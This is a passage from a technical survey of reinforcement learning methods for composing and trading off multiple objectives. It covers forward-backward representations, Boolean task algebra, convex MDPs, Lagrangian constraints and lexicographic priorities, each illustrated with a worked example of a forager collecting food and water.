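If F and B each have *d* entries, the task vector also has *d* entries, which must represent the whole reward function. Touati and Ollivier show that an exact representation exists if *d* is at least the number of state-action pairs. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that no smaller *d* is enough. Handling every reward exactly therefore takes as many entries as giving each state-action pair its own indicator.

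A much smaller *d* can be enough for a limited set of tasks. Touati and Ollivier give a hand-built example in which positions are arranged in a ring, like the hours on a clock face, and the agent can move one hour forward, move one hour back or stay put. Let B(s) be the two coordinates of position *s* on the circle, and let F be the coordinates of the position the agent would move to. Then F·B(target) is the cosine of the angle that would remain. For an agent at 3 o'clock with a target at 5, moving to 4 scores 0.87, staying scores 0.5 and moving to 2 scores 0. The best move always has the highest score, so *d* = 2 is enough to reach any single target.

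But suppose there are equal rewards at 12 and 4 o'clock. The sum of their vectors points to 2 o'clock, so the agent goes there and stays, without collecting either reward. If the rewards are at 12 and 6 o'clock, their vectors cancel, so z_r is zero and the agent has no reason to prefer any action.

In general, the agent replaces the reward with its projection onto the learned features, meaning the weighted sum of the entries of B that fits the reward best over the training data. Training pushes B towards E[BBᵀ] = I, and when this holds, the projection is

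r̂(s) = B(s)·z_r

The difference between *r* and r̂ is uncorrelated with every entry of B, so it adds nothing to z_r and doesn't affect the agent's policy. Two rewards with the same projection therefore produce the same policy. On the clock, a reward of 1 at both 12 and 4 o'clock has a projection of 1/6 at 2 o'clock and only 1/12 at 12 and 4. Computing this projection also requires a factor of 2 because B is not normalized.

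As Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, this makes the method closer to successor features than it first appears. F contains the successor features of a rescaled B. The method removes the need to choose features by hand, but with a finite *d*, the agent is guaranteed to be optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the entries of B.

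The learned features tend to capture long-range structure first, because it accounts for most of the variation in where policies end up. Touati and Ollivier expected small representations to blur local details, and found that in a discrete maze an agent with d = 25 often stopped next to its goal instead of reaching it. The blurring was much weaker with d = 75. A forager with a small representation might learn to go to the eastern half of the map but fail to distinguish a good bush from a poisonous one beside it. The user may care a great deal about that difference, but the training data contain no rewards from which the agent could learn this.

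Some objectives also require a different kind of policy. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) considers objectives that can be nonlinear in how often the agent visits each state. In one example, the best policy picks actions uniformly at random, and the standard method may fail to find it. The paper proposes a variant that covers a richer class of policies.

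### Results from zero-shot agents

In 2022, Touati and colleagues tested agents zero-shot on new rewards. On 13 simulated control tasks, forward-backward agents trained on a good dataset reached 85% of the score of agents trained on the same data with each task's reward. Successor features performed well with one method of learning features, based on the environment's transition structure, but inconsistently with the others.

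Later work has found problems with the training. F has to predict the visits of a policy that is defined through F, so each update to F also changes its target. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual proof of convergence fails for this reason, though training might still converge. In an environment with only three states, training had not reached an exact solution after 100,000 steps.

Their alternative, one-step FB, learns F and B only for the policy that collected the data, and then takes the action with the highest F(s, a)·z_r. This amounts to a single round of ordinary policy improvement, so it can miss plans that require several departures from the old policy, like taking road C and then the mixed exit at the fork. In the three-state environment, its errors fell below one in ten million. Its average scores on larger benchmarks were mixed (each row has its own scale):

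| Domain | Forward-backward | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Running cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Manipulating several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 |

ICVF, the best other method in the table's first three rows, and HILP, the best in the rest, both learn how far apart states are. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this helps on the last three rows, where the agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal. Neither version of the forward-backward method did well on the cube, even though z_r for a single goal is the goal's B.

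Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, report that forward-backward agents and HILP do much worse when given images instead of positions and velocities. In a HILP test on a standing task, the agent's reward estimates increased with the true return, but its value estimates tracked the return poorly. So the features seemed adequate to describe the task, and the weak point was predicting future features. Training the image encoder separately, to predict the next state and the action taken, fixed much of the problem.

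Scores don't always drop with images, however. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments on moving a cube, HILP's score fell from 30 to 8, but the forward-backward score rose from 2 to 12.

Researchers have also used these methods to build behavioural foundation models, which train once without task rewards and can then pursue any reward, goal or motion a user specifies. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) observes that zero-shot methods work well in simple environments but struggle with complex, unstable bodies, because unsupervised exploration rarely produces useful movements. Its method, FB-CPR, uses unlabelled movement data to keep the learned policies close to useful behaviour. The model can make a simulated humanoid copy motions, reach poses and maximize new rewards. The data presumably also limits which rewards the model handles well, since some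 may require movements unlike any it contains.

*BFM-Zero* (2025) trained a forward-backward model in simulation and transferred it to real humanoid robots. For tasks that the task-vector formula doesn't handle well, it searches for a better *z* by sampling candidates and testing them. This can make up for a poor projection, because the search scores each *z* by how well the robot performs. But it can only choose among policies the model has already learned.

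## Composing value functions with Boolean operators

A weighted sum of food and water features can't express "both" or "exactly one" without extra features. Another approach applies the logical operations to action values the agent has already learned. This gives exact results for one kind of task, where the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal.

Suppose the forager's camp lies on a circular path with 20 positions. An orchard, which has only food, is five steps away in one direction, and a spring, which has only water, is five steps away in the other. An oasis on the far side, ten steps away either way, has both. Each step gives a reward of −0.1. The forager can walk past a site or stop there, which ends the trip. Stopping gives 2 if the site meets the goal and −0.1 if it doesn't. There is no discounting.

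### "Or" as a maximum

When the goal is food, the best trip from the camp goes to the orchard and is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. When the goal is water, the best trip goes to the spring and is also worth 1.5. For "food or water", the forager can give each action the higher of its two optimal values. This is exact because every trip ends at a single site, and any site that meets "food or water" meets at least one of the two original goals. The best trip for the new goal is therefore the better of the best food trip and the best water trip.

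Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018) derived this rule in *Will it Blend?* from entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy, such as choosing actions at random. The penalty is a temperature τ multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The optimal policy is then random and favours higher-valued actions more strongly when τ is low.

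Let Z(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ), and let π̄ be the reference policy. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the optimal values satisfy

Z(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/τ) × Σ π̄(a′)Z(s′, a′)

where the sum is over the next actions a′. This equation is linear in Z. If several tasks have the same rewards everywhere except at the goals, any weighted sum of their solutions therefore solves another such task. With non-negative weights that sum to 1, the new task's goal rewards and optimal values are

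r = τ log Σ wₖ exp(rₖ/τ) and Q = τ log Σ wₖ exp(Qₖ/τ)

So the weights from earlier sections now apply to exponentiated values. With τ = 1 and weights of 0.9 on the food task and 0.1 on the water task, stopping at the orchard earns 1.91 and stopping at the spring earns 0.44. With τ = 0.1, the rewards are 1.99 and 1.77. As τ approaches zero, the formula becomes a plain maximum and the weights no longer affect the result.

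Van Niekerk and colleagues tested the rule in a video game with six objects, each a square or a circle in one of three colours. They trained one network to collect purple objects and another to collect blue ones, both from raw pixels. With no further training, an agent that used the maximum of the two networks' values took the shortest path to an object of either colour.

### "And" as an average

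To combine two entropy-regularised tasks with "and", Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) averaged the tasks' optimal values in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. This average approximates the optimal value of a task whose reward is the average of the two rewards. It never underestimates that value, but can overestimate it by an amount that depends on how much the two original policies disagree in the states the agent might reach.

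The bound measures disagreement between two policies by the Rényi divergence of order 1/2, which is −2 log Σ√(p·q), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities the policies give each action. If one policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the other with 40% and 60%, the divergence is 0.04. If the probabilities are 90% and 10% for one policy and 10% and 90% for the other, it is 1.02. Two deterministic policies that choose different actions have an infinite divergence, so the bound is uninformative for them. This is one reason to combine policies that keep some randomness.

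Haarnoja and colleagues trained a robot arm to stack Lego blocks and, separately, to avoid an obstacle while moving towards the target block. They ran each policy ten times with the obstacle in place. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still succeeded in 30% of trials. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks every time. In a simulated pushing task, the combined policies missed their targets by 0.09 to 0.15 on average, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained directly on the combined reward.

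But an average of rewards is still a weighted sum, so it isn't a strict "and". On the circular path, the average reward for stopping at the orchard, which has no water, is (2 − 0.1)/2 = 0.95. The oasis is five steps further, so the forager does better to walk on. If it were 15 steps further, reaching it would be worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the forager would stop at the orchard. Van Niekerk and colleagues saw a similar problem when they averaged the values for "blue" and "square". The agent usually did well at collecting the blue square, but it behaved suboptimally near beige squares.

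### Recording the value of every goal

Although "or" is a maximum, using the minimum of ordinary action values for "and" fails badly. From the camp, a step towards the orchard is worth 1.5 for food and 1.3 for water, since the forager would have to turn back to reach the spring. The minimum is 1.3, and by symmetry a step towards the spring also scores 1.3. If the forager steps towards the orchard, another step that way scores 1.2 and going back scores 1.4, so it goes back. It then walks to and fro beside the camp forever and never reaches the oasis.

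This happens because ordinary values describe only the best site for each task. From the camp, those sites are the orchard and the spring, so neither value contains information about the oasis.

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, therefore have the agent learn an extended value function, Q̄(s, g, a), which is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and later ending the episode at goal *g*, whether or not the current task rewards *g*. To make the agent learn the way to *g*, they add a large penalty for ending anywhere else. On the circular path, where no two positions are more than ten steps apart, their formula gives a penalty of at least (2 + 0.1) × 10 = 21. The ordinary value of an action is its highest extended value over all goals.

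They define the logical operations on rewards and apply the same operations to extended values:

- M₁ or M₂: max(Q̄₁, Q̄₂)
- M₁ and M₂: min(Q̄₁, Q̄₂)
- not M: Q̄_best + Q̄_worst − Q̄

Here Q̄_best is the extended value function for the task in which every goal earns the high reward, and Q̄_worst is the one for the task in which every goal earns the low reward. "Not" reflects each value about the midpoint between the two. The paper's central theorem is that these operations give the optimal extended values of the composed task, so the agent can act optimally on it straight away.

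The proof is short because all the tasks have the same dynamics and the same rewards on the way. The best route to a goal is then the same in every task, and

Q̄(s, g, a) = (return along the route to g) + (reward for ending at g)

The first term is the same for both tasks, so the maximum or minimum of two extended values is that term plus the maximum or minimum of the two final rewards. The formula for "not" adds the route's return twice and subtracts it once, so the return is counted once.

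These are the forager's extended values at the camp:

| Goal | Camp | Orchard | Spring | Oasis | Best site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every site counts | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Camp |
| No site counts | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.1 | Camp |
| Food | −0.1 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 1 | Orchard |
| Water | −0.1 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 1 | Spring |
| Food or water | −0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Orchard or spring |
| Food and water | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1 | Oasis |
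| Exactly one | −0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.1 | Orchard or spring |
| Neither | 2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.1 | Camp |

With the minimum, the forager now goes to the oasis. "Exactly one" is harder, since the best weighted sum for it gave both features zero weight. We can write it as "food or water, and not both". For the oasis, "food or water" and "food and water" both give 1. Negating the second gives 1 + (−1.1) − 1 = −1.1, and the minimum of 1 and −1.1 is −1.1. For the orchard, "food or water" gives 1.5 and "food and water" gives −0.6. Negating the second gives 1.5 + (−0.6) − (−0.6) = 1.5, so the minimum is also 1.5.

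The tasks obey all the usual laws of logic only if every goal has one of two rewards, high or low. If a site could have a reward midway between them, "not" would leave that reward unchanged, and "food and not food" would be half true there. The theorem about optimal values still holds with more than two rewards.

### Experiments and base tasks

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first used a grid world with four rooms and a goal in each. They trained an agent on two base tasks, reaching either top room and reaching either left room. The agent could then solve all 16 tasks expressible as logical combinations of the two, including the one that rewards only the bottom-right room, which neither base task rewarded.

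K base tasks can produce up to 2^(2^K) tasks, which is 256 for three and 65,536 for four. Combining them with "or" alone gives at most 2^K − 1. To choose the base tasks, the designer can give every goal a different binary code and use one task per digit. In a version with 40 goals, the researchers used seven base tasks, although six binary digits are enough to label 40 goals. A method that uses only "or" would need 40. Extended values took more experience to learn than ordinary ones, but only by a constant factor.

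They also trained networks to collect blue objects and squares in the video game that van Niekerk and colleagues used. Without further training, the composed networks could collect objects that were blue or square, both blue and square, or one but not the other.

### Goals the algebra excludes

The theorem requires deterministic dynamics, tasks that end at a goal, and rewards that differ between tasks only at the goals. These conditions suit a robot delivering a parcel to one of several rooms. They also suit the user who wanted at least 3 units each of food and water on every trip, if each of the four original trips counts as a goal. Trips A and C bring enough food, and trips B and C bring enough water, so combining the two requirements with "and" selects trip C.

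But the algebra describes only where an episode ends. "Food and water" means going to one place that has both, so the forager cannot use it to plan to collect food at the orchard and then water at the spring. The forager also cannot take the shortest route on one day and the driest on another, because the algebra requires tasks to share the same rewards along the way. It also excludes tasks without an end, such as keeping a room warm. Skill machines, a later extension, chain composed goals in a specified order.

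Some of these conditions seem to matter less in practice. Nangue Tasse and colleagues repeated the four-room experiment with rewards for getting closer to goals, different end states for different tasks, and moves that sometimes slipped. In most cases, the composed policies were optimal or very close to optimal.

### What the algebra amounts to

Each site's column in the table contains only two values. The orchard, for instance, is worth 1.5 in every task that counts it and −0.6 in every task that doesn't. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that this always happens under the algebra's assumptions when there are two possible goal rewards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues noted the pattern in 2022 but did not work out its consequences.

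A task is therefore a set of desired goals. "Or" is the union of two sets, "and" is their intersection, and "not" is the set of remaining goals. For a composed task, the agent copies the "every site counts" value for each desired goal and the "no site counts" value for every other goal. It needs to learn only these two extended value functions, however many goals there are. With 16 goals, the original method also learns four base tasks, which add no information.

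When the rewards are known, one extended value function is enough, because the two values in each column always differ by 2.1, the difference between the high and low rewards.

This doesn't affect the theorem, but it makes Nangue Tasse and colleagues' claim of a "super-exponential explosion in the agent's abilities" from a few base tasks less impressive. During its first base task, the agent already learns the way to every goal, including the goals that task doesn't reward, and the logical operations select among these routes. An agent that knows the way to 40 goals can pursue any of about a trillion sets of them, because 40 goals have that many subsets.

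Base tasks may still be useful when no one has listed which goals fit each description. The set-based method needs a list of the blue objects, whereas a network trained to collect blue objects can learn which ones are blue from rewards. However, learning to label goals is a much smaller problem than learning to reach them.

In grid worlds with up to 16 goals, both methods eventually reached optimal returns, but the set-based method needed less training and composed tasks faster. In the video game, the original method needed fewer training steps per network but trained more networks, so the set-based method needed less training overall.

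### Random outcomes

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also show why the simplification fails when outcomes are random. In a small version of their example, the forager can leave the camp in three ways. One path leads to the orchard and another to the spring, each with a reward of −0.5. A ferry has a reward of −0.125 but lands at either site with equal probability. Reaching a desired site gives a reward of 1, and reaching any other site gives 0.

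If the forager wants food, the path to the orchard is worth 0.5 and the ferry is worth 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. The same holds for water and the path to the spring. If the forager wants either good, the ferry is worth 0.875 because both landing sites satisfy it, but the maximum rule makes the forager take one of the paths and earn 0.5. The full example has a separate action for every non-empty set of goals, and each action is the only optimal one for its set. Ten goals give 1,023 different optimal actions, so no small collection of policies could cover them all.

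This is a worst case, and small amounts of randomness did little harm in the experiments. In the 16-goal grid world, both methods stayed close to optimal performance when moves rarely slipped, and fell further below it as the probability of slipping rose to 50%. The original method's performance fell faster, perhaps because each "not" combines three imperfect estimates. This difference did not appear in the video game.

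### Bounds for other functions of rewards

Exact composition is generally impossible without the algebra's assumptions, but the old values can still bound the new ones. Adamczyk and colleagues consider a new reward that is a function *f* of the old rewards at every step. Their setting allows random environments and tasks that never end. They require *f* to be continuous and to satisfy one of two sets of conditions, which roughly amount to curving upwards or downwards. Maximum, minimum, sign reversal and positively weighted sums all qualify, but a yes/no threshold does not because it is discontinuous.

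The new task's optimal value is at least the maximum of the old tasks' optimal values for "or", and at most their minimum for "and". The ferry is an example of the bound for "or", since its true value of 0.875 is above the maximum of 0.375. The earlier fork, where road C leads to a junction with three exits, illustrates the bound for "and" if the reward is the smaller of the food and water collected in a step. Road C has an optimal value of 0.9 for food and 0.9 for water, so the upper bound is 0.9. The true value is 0.72, from the mixed exit. If the mixed exit were closed, the bound would still be 0.9 but the true value would be 0.

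Adamczyk and colleagues bound the other side with a correction, Ĉ, which accumulates the errors in the estimate f(Q) along the agent's path:

f(Q) − Ĉ ≤ Q_new ≤ f(Q)

Ĉ is the optimal value of a further task, whose reward at each step is

f(Q(s, a)) − f(r(s, a)) − γE[max f(Q(s′, a′))]

with the maximum over the next action a′. This measures how much the estimate drops when the agent looks one step ahead. With the mixed exit closed, no exit gives both goods, so road C's correction is 0.9 − 0 − 0 = 0.9 and the lower bound is 0. With the exit open, the correction is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18, and the lower bound is 0.72. Both match the true values. In larger environments, however, computing the correction exactly means solving another reinforcement learning problem. An earlier paper from the same group, *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement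 Learning* (2022), uses a similar learned correction to recover exact values in the entropy-regularised case.

The easily computed side of the bound can still speed up learning. In a small grid world, Adamczyk and colleagues trained an agent on the "or" of two solved tasks and penalized value estimates that fell below the maximum of the old values. The estimates soon stopped violating the bound. When the researchers applied the bound only at test time, the agent performed well, but its learned estimates remained wrong.

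### Comparison with generalized policy improvement

Van Niekerk and colleagues take the maximum of optimal values, each for a different reward. GPI also takes a maximum, but over the old policies' values on the new task's reward.

| | GPI with successor features | Boolean task algebra |
|---|---|---|
| What it combines | Old policies, evaluated on the new task | The values of ending at each goal |
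| Tasks it covers | Any weighted sum of the reward features | Any logical combination of goal-reaching tasks |
| Where tasks may differ | Rewards at any step | Rewards at the goals only |
| Dynamics | Can be random | Deterministic |
| Guarantee | At least as good as every old policy | Optimal |

The two methods are more alike than they look in the table. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that choosing the action with the highest extended value over all goals is the same as GPI with one policy per goal. The tasks are also linear if the agent has one indicator feature per goal and another feature for the shared rewards along the way. With these features, the "exactly one" task on the circular path has weights of 2 on the orchard and the spring and −0.1 on the camp and the oasis.

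With a library of one policy per goal, GPI is optimal for all these tasks, because in a deterministic environment the best plan is always the best route to a single goal, which the library already contains. GPI would also handle goals with different degrees of reward, such as an oasis worth 2 and an orchard worth 1.5. So for goal-reaching tasks, the algebra lets the user name a set of goals with a logical formula instead of setting a weight for each one, but it doesn't extend what linear rewards can express.

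## Thresholds, balance and priorities over total outcomes

Extra features can make any single-step goal linear, but many goals concern totals over a whole trip or over many trips. For example, the user wants at least 3 units each of food and water on every trip. Of the forager's four trips, only C meets this request, bringing back 4 units of each.

The product of food and water expresses "and" for a single step but not for totals. If the forager collects four units of food and then four units of water, the product is 0 at every step, even though the trip meets the request.

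### Why no weights select trip C

We have already seen that no weights except (0, 0) make trip C the best. The reason is that its totals are a weighted average of those of trip A (10 units of food), trip B (10 units of water) and staying at home (D):

(4, 4) = 0.4 × (10, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 10) + 0.2 × (0, 0)

Under any weights, C's score is therefore the same average of the scores of A, B and D. An average is less than the largest of its numbers unless they are all equal, so C can be a best trip only if A, B and D tie. D always scores 0, so A and B must also score 0, which happens only if both weights are 0.

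C lies inside the triangle with corners A, B and D. This triangle is the convex hull of the four trips, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In any environment, no nonzero weights make a policy optimal if its feature expectations lie strictly inside the convex hull of those of all available policies. If they lie on the boundary, some nonzero weights make the policy optimal, though other policies may tie with it.

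Weights can select a balanced trip if it brings back enough. If C brought back 5 units of each good, it would lie on the edge between A and B and tie with them under weights (1, 1). With 6 units of each, C would be a new corner, and the same weights would select it because it would score 12, while A and B score 10 each.

### Each step, each trip or the long run

A utility function *u* can express goals that no weights can, but the designer has to decide what to apply it to. Mertens and colleagues distinguish three options. If φ₁, φ₂, … are the features at successive steps and G is the list of their discounted totals over an episode, the agent can maximize:

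- the utility of each step, E[u(φ₁) + γu(φ₂) + …]
- the utility of each episode, E[u(G)], known as expected scalarised returns
- the utility of the long-run averages, u(E[G]), known as scalarised expected returns

A patient who will have a treatment only once cares about the utility of that episode, while a company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about its average power use and delay. If *u* is a weighted sum, all three options give the same score, because averaging and adding can happen in any order.

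For other utility functions, they can disagree. Suppose the forager's utility is the smaller of its food and water:

| Option | Utility of each step, added up | Utility of each trip | Utility of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip A or trip B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trip C, one unit of each good per step | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Trip C, all the food and then all the water | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 0 | 0 | 5 |

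The coin flip averages 5 units of each good, but every trip lacks one of them. A user with a large storeroom should prefer the coin flip, while a user who has to eat and drink from each trip should prefer C.

Successor features can handle the utility of each step, since the designer can add it as a feature. The other two options need different methods.

### Balance in the long run

A utility function is concave if the utility of an average is never below the average of the utilities. The smaller of two amounts is concave, as are many functions that reward balance. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can maximize a concave utility of long-run averages by solving a sequence of ordinary linear tasks. The paper calls these problems convex Markov decision processes because maximizing a concave function is the same as minimizing its negative,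 which is convex.

A simple version of the method keeps a running average μ̄ of the feature expectations of the policies found so far. In each round, it sets the weight on each feature to the amount by which utility would rise per extra unit of that feature, given the current average. It then finds an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the mix:

w = ∇u(μ̄), then μ̄ ← (1 − α)μ̄ + αμ

Here ∇u is the gradient of the utility, μ contains the new policy's feature expectations, and α is the new policy's share of the mix.

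When utility is the smaller of food and water, all the weight goes on whichever good is scarcer. If the forager starts with trip A, it has no water, so the weights become (0, 1) and it adds trip B. Mixing the two trips equally gives an average of (5, 5) and a utility of 5. Adding A again lowers the utility to 3.33 and adding B restores it to 5, but these swings shrink as the mix grows. After 101 rounds the utility is 4.95.

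Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm is an example of this method. Its weights are the expert's averages minus the learner's, which is the gradient of a utility that falls as the squared distance between the two grows.

Zahavy and colleagues prove that the error can shrink in proportion to 1/√K over K rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Successor features suit the method because every round is a linear task, so an agent with a convex coverage set could find the best policy for each new weight vector without further learning.

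The agent has to keep the whole mix of policies, not just the final weights. With weights of (1, 1), the coin flip is optimal, but so is always taking A or always taking B, so an agent that had only the weights might take trip A every time. Zahavy and colleagues show that some concave goals have no fixed reward with the same optimal policies. These goals require randomness, but any fixed reward has an optimal policy that never randomizes. The guarantee in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also applies to a mixture of policies.

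The method also depends on concavity. A utility that equals 1 when the agent averages at least 3 units of each good, and 0 otherwise, is not concave. Its gradient is 0 almost everywhere, so it gives the agent no useful weights. For goals like this, the framework of Zahavy and colleagues still gives upper and lower limits on the best achievable score, but the mix it finds may fall short of that score.

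### Limits on averages

The designer can treat a threshold on an average as a constraint instead. Suppose the user wants as much food as possible, provided that the forager averages at least 3 units of water per trip. The standard approach adds the constraint to the objective with a weight λ ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier:

food + λ(water − 3)

If λ is below 1, the forager always takes trip A and gets no water. If λ is above 1, it always takes trip B and gets no food. The best plan takes A on 70% of trips and B on 30%, which averages 7 units of food and 3 of water. This plan is optimal only at λ = 1, where every mix of A and B is equally good. The multiplier also gives the rate at which food trades off against water, since requiring one more unit of water would reduce the food by one unit.

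The agent usually doesn't know the right λ in advance, so it raises λ when it collects too little water and lowers λ when it collects more than it needs:

λ ← max(0, λ − η(water collected − 3))

Suppose the step size η is 0.1 and λ is 0.95. The forager takes trip A, which raises λ to 1.25, so it next takes trip B, which lowers λ to 0.55. If it continues like this, it takes A seven times and B three times in every ten trips, as it should, but λ never settles. If we froze λ at any of these values, the forager would take the same trip every time.

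In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues therefore keep updating λ after training. They add λ to the state and train one policy that acts well for every value of λ. They prove that this agent meets its constraints in the long run and that its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest possible gap between a step's reward and its required average. The proof assumes that some policy can satisfy every constraint by some margin. If each trip counts as a step, B is 7 for the forager and the bound allows a loss of up to 2.45 units of food per trip, although the actual loss is 0.

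Their main example is an agent that monitors two regions and must spend at least a third of its time in each, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. Under the best policy, it spends a third of its time in each of the three places. If all three places give equal reward, every policy scores the same. If the rewards differ, some other policy scores higher than the best one.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) combines multipliers with the method for concave goals and applies both to a warehouse problem. For each setting of the multipliers, the learner solves a sequence of linear tasks.

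*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplier, λ, to choose among a language model's responses without retraining the model. One model scores each response's helpfulness *r* and another its harm *c*. The goal is to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm within a limit, so the combined score is r − λc. Average harm falls as λ rises, so binary search on a small set of prompts can find the right λ. The language model then writes several responses to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest combined score.

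A fixed λ can work here because the objective also penalizes departures from the original model. The optimal policy is then random:

P(response) ∝ P_original(response) × exp((r − λc)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. A small change in λ changes these probabilities only slightly, whereas it can make the forager switch from always taking A to always taking B. If the forager chose between A and B by a rule like this, with equal original probabilities and β = 1, a fixed λ of about 0.92 would make it take B on 30% of trips.

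For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the method set λ to 0.6. Smaller values exceeded the limit on average harm, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Separate reward and cost models rated responses to 1,024 test prompts. By these ratings, the method had the best trade-off among those that left the language model unchanged, but a model fine-tuned for both goals did better.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, however, changing λ made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that this judge merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other raters. That is plausible, but the size of the benefit still depends on the judge. The limit also applies only to average harm, so many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones.

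### Goals for every trip

If the utility applies to each trip separately, the best action depends on what the forager already has. With one stop left, it should go to the spring if it has only food and to the orchard if it has only water. A policy that knows only the forager's location can't make this choice, so the designer has to add the running totals to the state. The reward for each step can then be the increase in utility:

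r = u(totals after the step) − u(totals before the step)

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the final totals, because the intermediate utilities cancel. If utility is the smaller of the food and water totals, the first unit of food earns 0 and a unit of water collected after it earns 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then maximize the expected utility of a trip.

Tracking running totals enlarges the state space. With whole-number totals from 0 to 10, tracking two features multiplies the number of states by 121, and tracking five multiplies it by 161,051. Knowing the goal can reduce the number of states needed. For "at least 3 units of each" with two features, the agent only has to distinguish totals of 0, 1, 2 and "3 or more" for each feature, which makes 16 combinations.

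Old policies are also harder to reuse. Ordinary successor features predict average totals, which don't determine the average utility of a trip, as the coin flip shows. Mertens and colleagues point to a distributional version of successor features, which lets an agent evaluate old policies on some goals that depend on risk.

### Priorities

Some users have strict priorities, such as "get as much food as possible, and use water only to break ties". This is called a lexicographic ordering because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. It ranks the four trips in the order A, C, B, D.

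Weights can reproduce this ranking. C beats B if 4w₁ + 4w₂ > 10w₂, so the weight on food must be more than 1.5 times the weight on water. If the weight on water is also positive, the rest of the ranking follows. For example, weights (2, 1) give the trips scores of 20, 12, 10 and 0.

This works for any finite list of outcomes, because the designer can make the weight on food large enough that the smallest nonzero difference in food outweighs the largest difference in water. But the required ratio of weights depends on the outcomes, and if the forager can mix trips, food can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Taking trip A one time in 100 and otherwise staying at home averages 0.1 units of food, so the user prefers it to always taking trip B. To match this preference, the weight on food has to be more than 100 times the weight on water. If the forager takes trip A one time in 1,000, the weight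 has to be more than 1,000 times as large, and no ratio is large enough for every mix.

Very large weights also magnify prediction errors. If food counts 1,000 times as much as water, an error of 0.1 units in the predicted food outweighs a difference of 99 units of water.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) avoids weights by learning separate action values for each reward. In each state, the agent keeps the actions whose value for the top priority is within a tolerance τ of the best. Among these, it keeps the actions within τ of the best for the next priority, and so on. With a tolerance of 1, the forager keeps only trip A. With a tolerance of 6, it keeps both A and C when comparing food. It also keeps both when comparing water, because A's 0 units are within 6 of C's 4. It then picks one of the two at random.

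They prove that this method finds a lexicographically optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and τ is smaller than any difference between action values (presumably excluding exact ties). The designer usually can't know how small τ must be. But for any τ, the eventual loss on the top priority is at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 1 if τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

They also give a version based on multipliers, in which the agent first finds out how much food it can get, then maximizes water while still getting almost that much food. With an ordinary constraint, the designer has to choose the amount in advance. If the forager has to average 3 units of food and otherwise maximize water, it takes A on 30% of trips and B on 70%, whereas with food as a strict priority it always takes A.

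Thresholded lexicographic methods combine the two ideas by counting food only up to a threshold. With a threshold of 3, trips A and C tie on food, and the method selects C because it has more water. No choice of weights can select C.

The method is less reliable when the agent has to act over several steps. Suppose the forager already has 3 units of food and can now collect either 3 more or 10 units of water. It should collect the water. But action values count only future rewards, so a method that compares them with the threshold ignores the food already collected and sends the forager for more. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier methods lacked guarantees because the Bellman equation does not apply to them, and that they sometimes failed to reach the goal. They propose fixes and a new algorithm that changes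 the policy directly, but claim only that the algorithm has the potential to solve these problems.

### What no single reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider goals that rank policies by their expected returns on several rewards. They prove that if a single reward function reproduces such a ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. So if no weighted sum can express the goal, choosing a different reward for each state and action won't help. They compare the result to a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which says that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

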